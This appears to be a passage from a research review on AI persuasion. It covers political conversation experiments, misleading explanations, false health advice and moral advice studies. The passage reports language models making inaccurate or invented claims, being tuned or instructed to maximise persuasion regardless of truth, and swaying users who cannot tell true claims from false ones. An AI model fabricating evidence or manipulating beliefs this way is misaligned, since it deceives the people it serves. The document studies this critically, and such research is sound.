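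Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extreme explanation of it. For the extreme version, the researchers asked the model for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One extreme explanation began "Ladies and gentlemen" and described a woman who worked 28 hours a week as "a beacon of success and prosperity".

None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. People followed the AI more often when they read neutral explanations than when they saw only its predictions. This increase seemed smaller with the extreme explanations. Readers may have noticed the bad arguments, or they may have disliked the exaggeration. The explanations were similar in length and reading level, but the extreme ones combined fallacies with exaggeration, so the experiment can't separate these two reactions. The smaller increase may also have been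 due to chance.

The neutral explanations may be the more worrying ones, even though they were not meant to deceive. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on the AI largely when its predictions were wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 14 cases out of 20, and explanations lead someone to follow one more correct prediction and one more incorrect one. Her total score stays the same, but her reliance rises by one case in 14 on correct predictions and by one in 6, more than twice as much, on incorrect ones. GPT-4o could give sensible-sounding reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and readers had trouble telling which predictions were wrong.

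A text can have the features of persuasive writing without persuading people. Marusich and colleagues used automatic measures to confirm that the explanations differed in how persuasive their language was, but the extreme explanations did not get people to follow the AI more than the neutral ones did. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when its models' ratings of how persuasive an argument was did not closely match how people actually changed their minds.

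### Style without a change in quality

Changing the quality of an argument usually changes its style too. A model told to invent evidence may add numbers and named sources, and one told to use fallacies may use more emotional language. Even if researchers keep the length the same, they can't be sure which change readers responded to. They could instead vary the style and keep the quality constant.

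*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 participants false health information. The participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each sent it one question. The replies were more conversational for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

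People found the chattier version more credible, even when its claims were blatantly wrong. The researchers varied the friendliness of the reply, not the truth of its claims or the quality of its reasoning, so argument quality probably doesn't explain the difference in credibility. But all the advice was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style helps falsehoods more than truths.

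Liao and Sundar also found that a small warning icon did not reduce trust in the chatbot. They gave some participants a button to verify the information, and nearly half of them clicked it. Those who did trusted the chatbot less, though this may be partly because people who already had doubts had more reason to click. Still, it is easier to catch a false premise by comparing it with a source than by reading the argument alone.

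Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separately varied the detail and confidence of an AI's replies. The detailed replies had more facts, statistics and citations. The researchers varied confidence with hedges such as "might" and assertive words such as "clearly". The 304 American participants judged factual claims and statements of opinion before and after reading a reply.

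Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident replies also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides, so a deceptive argument could lose some of its effect by sounding too sure. People also quite often moved away from the AI's position, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it was arguing for. A good argument can fail for the same reason if its position is unclear.

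An argument's quality depends partly on its detail and confidence. An extra statistic adds evidence if it is true and relevant, and a hedge is appropriate when the evidence is uncertain. Wu and colleagues measured how people responded to these features, but not whether people could tell when the features were justified.

How much this mixing of quality and style matters depends on what researchers are testing. They can reasonably include the extra statistics when testing whether letting a model lie makes it more persuasive, because a liar would use them too. To test whether readers can detect a lie, they need to change a true statistic into a false one and keep the rest of the argument the same.

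### Bad inferences and false premises

Bad inferences are plausibly easier to notice than misleading facts, since a reader can often spot them without looking anything up. The experiments offer some support for this. Invalid explanations were less effective for false headlines, and in the comparison of strategies, invented or selective facts worked better than honest ones, while logical fallacies did not.

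But there is about as much evidence on the other side. Invalid explanations worked just as well as valid ones against true headlines, and demanding that others disprove a claim was one of the two most successful strategies. In the older Dutch experiment on the oral exam, students almost never mentioned plainly visible flaws. The people who thought aloud for Yeo and colleagues did notice suspicious numbers, though, so false premises don't always escape attention.

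These experiments don't establish that people notice bad inferences more readily than false premises, because none of them varied the two independently within the same argument. A proper test would use four versions of each message, combining true or false premises with good or bad inferences, all matched for length, tone and number of statistics. Researchers would also have to ask readers both what they noticed and whether they changed their minds, because someone can spot a flaw and still be persuaded.

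## Political conversations, the number of claims and their accuracy

A campaign can ask a language model to be persuasive without telling it to lie or specifying which claims to make. Finding out how accurate the model's claims are, and whether accuracy affects its success, requires checking them across a very large number of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments, which tested 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations about British politics. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which brings the total number of participants reported to 76,977.

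For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight sets of instructions for the model. In one set, the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each recommended one approach: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, showing that other people agree, drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or debating in the style of the British Parliament. The last set described all six approaches and let the model choose.

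The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Instructions to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, although both techniques came from research on how people persuade each other. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

### Counting and checking the claims

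GPT-4o picked out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, from 668,823 messages written by the models. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, with a short justification and links to its sources. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that standard.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted and scored the claims in 198 of the messages. Their results correlated closely with the model's (0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy). But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and the researchers picked them to range from very inaccurate to very accurate. It is easier to agree on such a sample than on typical messages, most of which are largely accurate. The automatic scores are therefore better for comparing large groups of conversations than for judging a single claim.

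Neither the number of claims nor their accuracy score measures how well the claims support the conclusion. In an argument about health spending, the average wage of nurses and the colour of a hospital's front door would each count as one claim. David Rand, who worked on these experiments, acknowledges in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the scores also can't detect paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

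### More claims, more persuasion

Claim density and persuasion rose together. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the average number of claims and the average persuasive effect was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation is very uncertain because there were only eight instructions (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the figure was 75% among models that their developers had already trained for general use.

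The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to present facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Post-training for persuasion also increased the number of claims, though by less. The most successful method used a reward model, a second model that picked the draft reply with the highest predicted effect. With Meta's Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It made a small Llama model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

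The replies the reward model chose added only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. An extra claim may have a larger effect in a conversation with few claims, but the reward model probably also selected for something other than the number of claims, possibly better reasoning, a warmer tone or more striking examples.

### The cost in accuracy

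Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to present facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
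|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama trained to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| The most persuasive combinations instead of the average one | +6.5 | −14.0 |

The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

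People can hear more true claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. If GPT-4o made 25 claims with 62% accuracy when instructed to present facts, a listener heard about 15 true claims and 10 false ones. If it made 10 claims with 78% accuracy without that instruction, she heard about 8 true claims and 2 false ones. The instruction therefore roughly doubled the number of true claims and at least quadrupled the number of false ones. Whether that left her better informed depends on how much the false claims mattered.

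Making a model more persuasive doesn't always make it less accurate. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same general training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. The loss of accuracy seems to come from some ways of making models more persuasive, especially pressing them for facts. A model pressed for more facts than it can reliably supply may make some up, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

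### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims were a byproduct of these models making more claims, and not what made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to present facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

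This comparison involved far more people than the earlier experiment on invented statistics, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, a change this small would make little difference. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which invented evidence was more persuasive than honest evidence.

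The researchers also compared conditions across all three experiments, using a statistical model that held the total number of claims fixed. Conditions with more false claims were not detectably more persuasive. This is better evidence, but with the total fixed, every extra false claim replaces a true one. The result therefore suggests only that false claims persuade no better than true ones, and false claims may still persuade people.

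Suppose a model argues for a policy with ten true claims and ten invented ones, and each claim moves the listener by 0.3 points. The invented claims then produce 3 of the 6 points, though twenty true claims would have worked equally well. If a weak case has only ten true claims to support it, inventing ten more lets the model argue it as successfully as a strong case with twenty. False claims can therefore be a byproduct in the researchers' sense and still remove the advantage of having the better case.

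### Expert persuaders and an AI at human speed

In their later contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the number of claims matters by slowing the AI down. The debaters had chosen ten policy positions they expected to argue well, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they still persuaded people less than the AI did. The 19 canvassers, professional fundraisers who go door to door or approach people in the street, finished 5.9 points behind the AI, although half of them had held around 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers.

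Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to the length and speed of the debaters' original messages.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average wait for a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
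|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted version, and its advantage disappeared. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points.

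This is the most direct evidence on whether the models beat experts because they argue better. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people do, they were no more convincing than a well-prepared debater. The case for each policy was the same with or without these limits, so the extra 4.2 points can't have come from the models defending a stronger position.

However, the limit reduced the number of claims and may also have made the individual arguments worse, because a 55-word reply leaves less room to explain how a fact supports the conclusion or to answer an objection. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may also have tired listeners or given them time to think of objections. The experiment shows that length and speed together produced the advantage, but not which of their effects on the conversation mattered.

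Listeners' ratings suggest that what the AI said mattered more than how it said it. Their ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

Such ratings are an uncertain guide to what persuaded people, as another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve. But participants rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had persuaded them, including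 questions about strategies it hadn't been told to use. The researchers note that people may simply have been reporting that they felt convinced.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect (measured by R²), while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had recognised and ignored false claims, counting only the accurate ones should have improved the prediction.

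The gap between 89% and 75% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from only 13 averages, and because an automatic checker probably makes more mistakes judging whether claims are accurate than counting them. Those extra mistakes would weaken the prediction based on accuracy even if listeners did respond more to true claims.

The coached debaters also fit the pattern poorly. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12, more than twice as many, and was no more persuasive. In the same experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 12 times as many claims as uncoached debaters and beat them by 6 points. If each doubling of claims always brought the same gain, the slowed-down AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2 points. Good debaters may choose better claims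 or use them more skilfully, which the number of claims would not measure.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging them one by one.

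These explanations imply different things about the listener's reasoning. If she adds up relevant evidence, she is reasoning well, provided the claims are true and the speaker hasn't hidden the other side. If she finds the one argument that bears on her own concerns, that may be a good reason to change her mind, and the other claims didn't influence her. If she is impressed by the length of the list, she is using a shortcut, known in the elaboration likelihood model as a cue. This shortcut may serve her well with people, who usually have to know a subject to make many claims about it, but it is much less useful with a language model that can list claims for almost any position in a second.

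An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some listeners the five most relevant claims and others the same five plus fifteen weak ones. If people respond to the number of claims, the weak ones should make the case more persuasive. If people judge each claim on its merits, the weak ones should add little and could even make the case less persuasive, as weak arguments did in Obermaier and Koch's studies of human audiences.

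In the quiz experiments with cash bonuses, Claude's success was associated with its use of words expressing total certainty. The contest with the experts is evidence against this explanation for the AI's lead, because the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and adjusting for them did not reduce the lead.

### What the averages leave open

Most of the evidence on claim density compares groups of conversations rather than individual ones, because differences between listeners can distort individual comparisons. A curious listener may ask more questions, hear more claims in reply, and also be easier to persuade, so the claims would seem persuasive even if they had no effect. Randomly assigned instructions avoid this problem, because curious listeners are equally likely to receive any of them.

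Random assignment shows that telling a model to present facts made it more persuasive and increased the number of claims it made. It doesn't show that the additional claims caused the gain in persuasiveness. The instruction asked for "high-quality" evidence, so the model may also have improved its arguments by making them more relevant or more specific, but nobody scored how well the arguments supported their conclusions.

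Averages also hide how much people differ. Suppose one group hears 10 claims and moves by 8 points on average, while another hears 40 and moves by 13. Within each group, some people move by 50 points and others move slightly away from the position being argued. The number of claims then accounts for all of the difference between the two averages but very little of the variation among individuals. A figure of 89% for group averages is therefore compatible with a weak relationship at the individual level.

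In the contest with the experts, every persuader argued for the same ten positions and no one argued the other side, so the results also can't show whether a weaker case would have been less persuasive with the same number of claims.

### Listeners' sense of being misled

After each conversation in the contest, listeners rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

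This correlation reflects what individual listeners noticed, rather than differences between conditions. It fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which people rated the less accurate model's arguments as stronger. The correlation may be low partly because the errors were small, such as a slightly wrong figure, which would hardly count as making things up. But if people could reliably sense when a persuader was inventing evidence, it should have been well above 0.05.

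As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the accuracy of AI persuasion will therefore depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the models. In the contest, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Candidates for office

Hause Lin and colleagues published a study of elections in *Nature* in the same week that the 2025 experiments appeared in *Science*. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Lin's team told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before elections there in 2025.

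In the American experiment, the conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than a typical political advertisement achieves. Most of this increase came from people who had initially opposed the candidate. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by 10 points or more. Voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, but far fewer of those about psychedelics.

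The researchers sorted the models' messages by 27 persuasive strategies, and supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Most of the claims they checked were accurate. But models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to be truthful. This difference appeared in different countries and with different models.

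Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information that favours one side. The training text could contain more accurate material supporting left-leaning candidates, or it could repeat false claims made by politicians and their supporters. The fact-checking might also have been harsher on one side. None of these explanations would show that the right-leaning candidates were the worse choice, because a model can make inaccurate claims in support of the better candidate.

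The less accurate side still persuaded people. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that models arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters toward him, and models arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters toward her. The article also says that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. Neither study supports so strong a claim, because Lin and colleagues instructed the models on both sides to be truthful, and in the 2025 experiments the model told to fabricate was barely less accurate than the one without that instruction.

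### Whether people are moved by evidence

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, takes both studies as good news about human reason. The models succeeded by citing evidence and making arguments, as people do, rather than by using secret verbal tricks or exploiting personal details. This worked better than the techniques psychologists had recommended. Stafford adds that we have long had books full of lies, which could in principle persuade anyone of anything, and that society has ways to deal with them. If models spread falsehoods, Stafford argues, people will learn to distrust them, so in the long run the advantage will go to whoever's case best fits the truth.

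Stafford is right that presenting facts persuaded people more than stories and moral appeals did. In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, the conversations failed when the model offered no counter-evidence. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, and a listener who knows little about a policy and hears several true facts in its favour has some reason to think better of it. Much human campaigning is selective or misleading too, so an accurate model could improve on what voters would otherwise hear.

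People who are moved by evidence should respond differently to good and bad evidence, and these results show little sign of that. In the contest with the experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People responded to material that looked like evidence. This may be reasonable, since a listener can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and has no particular reason to think the speaker is lying. But her change of mind is still weak evidence that the claims were true.

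Stafford's argument therefore depends on people learning to distrust unreliable models, which requires them to find out when a model was wrong. Listeners in the contest could not tell, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues people kept following an adviser that was always wrong unless someone showed them the correct answers. Journalists and fact-checkers can point out errors in public claims, but few of them will see a private conversation.

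People can also lose trust in a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and distrust helps them form accurate beliefs only if it falls mainly on unreliable models. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, so distrust made them less likely to accept a view with expert support.

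Stafford also thinks the models were not very persuasive, and writes that they did not clearly outperform a static message. But in the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. He has better grounds for doubting how long the effects last.

Stafford says in passing that the models' behaviour resembles what philosophers call bullshit, speech meant to have an effect regardless of whether it is true. This describes the reward model well, since it chose replies only by their predicted effect. It also undercuts his more hopeful conclusion, because a persuader of this kind will use true claims when they are the most persuasive available and false claims when those work equally well.

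### What remained after ten months

If people changed their minds because of reasons they understood and accepted, one might expect the change to last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone in the contest, and 2,782 people rated the policies again. This was five to ten months after their conversations, and about ten months for most of them.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later.

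Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months can't consist only of careless answers or attempts to please the researchers. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that survived, but it barely applies to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those could have come from politeness that ended with the conversation, or equally from real changes of mind that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard the other side.

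The researchers also use the results to ask how carefully people had listened. Long, rapid messages may leave little time to think of objections, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed without much thought fade sooner. If the AI had persuaded people this way, its effect should have faded faster than the human one. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. These percentages are too uncertain to rank, because the confidence intervals are consistent with either effect having almost disappeared or kept about a quarter of its size.

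Even a precise result would be only indirect evidence about the quality of the reasons. A listener may think hard about an invented statistic, find that it supports the conclusion, and hold the resulting opinion for years because nobody corrects the statistic. Another may hear an excellent argument and forget it within a month, remembering only that she came to favour the policy. She would then have no reply to the next good argument against it.

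In other follow-ups, persistence varied with the subject. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third remained in the American election study. When GPT-4 Turbo argued against people's belief in conspiracy theories, nearly all of the effect remained after two months. This may be because voters keep hearing both sides on taxes and immigration, whereas few people regularly hear new arguments that the moon landing was faked. The arguments against conspiracy theories may also have been more conclusive. The follow-ups can't separate these explanations, because the studies differed in their participants, models and questions.

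Comparing how quickly the effects of accurate and inaccurate conversations fade would be more informative. People who heard true claims may later come across the same facts elsewhere, while people who heard false ones may come across corrections. If so, accurate conversations could have a larger effect than inaccurate ones after several months, even if they did not at first. If both effects faded at the same rate, there would be less reason to rely on time to correct the errors listeners miss.

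### Effects outside paid studies

Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in a real campaign. The participants were paid, and conversations in the contest with the experts typically lasted 14 minutes. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters can ignore a chatbot and that many other messages compete for their attention. The number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

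Participants in the 2025 experiments averaged seven exchanges, though they needed only two to be paid. Many people already discuss politics with chatbots without being paid. A few such conversations a year might not change opinions for long, given how much the effects had faded by the follow-up. Nobody yet knows whether frequent conversations would sustain the change in opinion or increase it, or what would happen if a second model argued the opposite.

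## Moral questions

Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers need other ways to judge whether better arguments persuade people more. They can check whether the reasons a model gives are relevant to the choice and consistent with one another and with what the model recommends in similar cases. They can also have a model argue for opposite conclusions and compare how often each argument persuades people.

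This test doesn't require knowing which conclusion is true. If an act is either right or wrong, only one of the two conclusions can be true. If the model argues for both equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 regardless of which one is true.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

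They showed these answers to people who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

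People's judgments followed the advice in both versions, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so many of them must have been mistaken.

The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignore advice are probably more likely to forget it, so excluding those who forgot may have made the advice look more influential. Every participant received advice, so the experiment shows the difference between the effects of the two kinds of advice but not the size of each effect.

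People may have followed ChatGPT because of its arguments or just because it told them what to do. To find out, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice about the bridge dilemma. About half received only the recommendation, without the argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor".

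| Supposed source | Argument included | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The average gap between people given the two kinds of advice was 50 percentage points when the advice included an argument and about 57 points when it didn't. The difference between these gaps has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so the arguments could have widened the gap by 3 points at most. People found the advice more plausible when it included an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it.

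The published version of this study, *Justification optional* (2026), suggests that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. A result from Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, fits this explanation. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts, and this was not related to their trust in AI. But advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect.

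The trolley problem may also be a poor test of whether arguments have an effect, because the question already contains the main reasons. Anyone who considers pushing a man off a bridge to save five others already knows that it would kill one person and save five, so the deleted sentences may have added little.

### Why deference matters more in ethics

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on the moral app seems wrong to many people, even if its answers are correct, although relying on Google Maps seems fine.

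Relying on the app would be worrying even if it were unbiased and accurate. Howell considers a man with amnesia who finds out what he used to believe. If he learns that he believed his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again, but it seems odd for him to go back to thinking abortion is wrong just because he once thought so, even though his past self had no reason to manipulate him.

Howell thinks that whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains her belief. If advice leads her to see the reasons for herself, and she now believes because of them, she isn't deferring. Some kinds of deference also trouble him less than others. Trusting a scientist about whether an animal can suffer seems fine, even if the answer settles whether to eat it, but adopting a new basic value on someone's word is much more troubling.

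Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that a person who defers to someone else's moral judgment may know that an act is wrong without understanding why. On her account, someone with moral understanding is able to follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and use the same kind of reason to reach the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities take practice, and hearing the answer isn't enough to acquire them. Understanding also affects the moral worth of a person's actions. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

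Howell's own explanation concerns character. As Hills summarises it, a person who takes a moral belief on trust may lack the feelings and motives that usually go with it, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs.

Other philosophers see less of a problem. Paulina Sliwa argues that the standard examples seem odd for other reasons, such as the question being so controversial that nobody is a reliable source on it. Karen Jones describes a man who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and argues that he should take women's word about what is sexist. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment should sometimes rely on someone else's.

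Deferring to a reliable adviser can still lead people to the truth, but their changes of mind then reflect the adviser's reliability rather than the quality of its argument on that occasion. People may also struggle to find out whether an adviser is reliable. In the experiments on factual questions, they learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the correct answers, which are rarely available for moral questions. Howell points out that someone could test an adviser on moral questions she can already judge and then trust it on others, but this works only if the adviser is about as good at the others.

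### Advice about everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues studied dilemmas that people might take to a chatbot. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers it would sell for $300 online.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK considered six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice always favored the selfish option for some participants and the generous option for others. The researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what the person in the dilemma should do.

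The study labelled its advice as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Selfish advice left people about 13 points closer to the selfish option than generous advice did under one label, and about 15 points closer under the other. The 2-point difference between the labels has a margin of error of about 11 points. The study therefore found no evidence that the label mattered, but it could have missed an effect nearly as large as that of the advice itself.

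The second study tested whether an adviser's past performance mattered. Each of 490 people answered one dilemma and then tried out "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered it again.

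The adviser with the bad record was at least as persuasive as the one with the good record. Selfish and generous advice moved people 24 points apart when the adviser had a good record and 29 points apart when the record was bad. The margin of error was about 10 points, so a good record could have added at most about 5 points to the effect of the advice. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than the first study provided.

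Participants had noticed the bad advice. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useless adviser's quality at −33 after two questions, compared with 38 for the useful one. After the useless adviser gave sensible advice about the dilemma, its rating rose to about 1. Participants may have followed this advice because its reasons were good, which would be a sensible way to treat an unreliable source. They may also have deferred to the adviser because the advice looked competent.

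Perceived quality was a poor guide to persuasion in these studies. In the first, participants rated the generous advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39. In the second, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for generous advice. Answers to such dilemmas tend to start on the generous side, which leaves selfish advice more room to change them, so the result doesn't show that people prefer bad arguments.

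### How much the reasons added

In the third study, Landes and colleagues had AdviceAI recommend the selfish option to 663 people, using one of three versions of the advice. One version gave relevant reasons, such as what the seller could do with an extra $100. Another gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. The last gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

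The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points toward the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The published averages imply that relevant reasons moved people about 10 points toward the selfish option, but the 3-point difference from the recommendation without reasons was not statistically significant.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. If they are right, advice has to be good enough to avoid looking ridiculous, but improving it further doesn't make people more likely to defer to it.

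There is good evidence for a floor on argument quality, since the absurd version did about 14 points worse than the version without reasons, with a margin of error of about 4 points. It is less certain that absurd reasons backfire. The researchers had not predicted this, and the study had no group that answered twice without receiving advice, so some of the change in answers could be ordinary drift.

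The evidence against a gradient is much weaker. The margin of error on the 3-point difference is also about 4 points, so relevant reasons may have added anything from nothing to 7 points, which would double the effect of the recommendation alone. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which here is about 9 points, more than the entire effect of the recommendation alone.

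The relevant reasons were not very good either. The advice about the laptop included the claim that the uncle would probably understand, but left out the fact that the seller had already agreed to the sale. The version without reasons repeated the two prices, and the higher price is the main reason to sell online. The study therefore compared a one-sided argument with a text from which readers could infer the most important part of that argument.

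This may explain why removing reasons had so little effect here, even though conversations about conspiracy theories stopped persuading people once the model could no longer present counter-evidence. Believers in a conspiracy theory often don't know the facts against it, but everyone can see the appeal of an extra $100.

A better test of whether persuasion increases with argument quality would use a series of arguments for the same conclusion, ranging from weak to strong. Moral philosophers could rate the arguments without knowing how persuasive they had been, and researchers could then check whether the higher-rated ones had changed more minds. Participants' own ratings would be unsuitable, because here too people rated advice with reasons more highly without being detectably more persuaded by it.

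Even a well-established floor would offer limited protection. It would stop arguments about sentient laptops, but language models rarely produce those unless asked. A bad moral argument from a current model is more likely to be fluent and relevant but omit something important, as the argument about the laptop did.

### Models with opposite moral principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that some moral rules apply whatever the consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they produce the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the versions and judged after each discussion whether a harmful act was appropriate.

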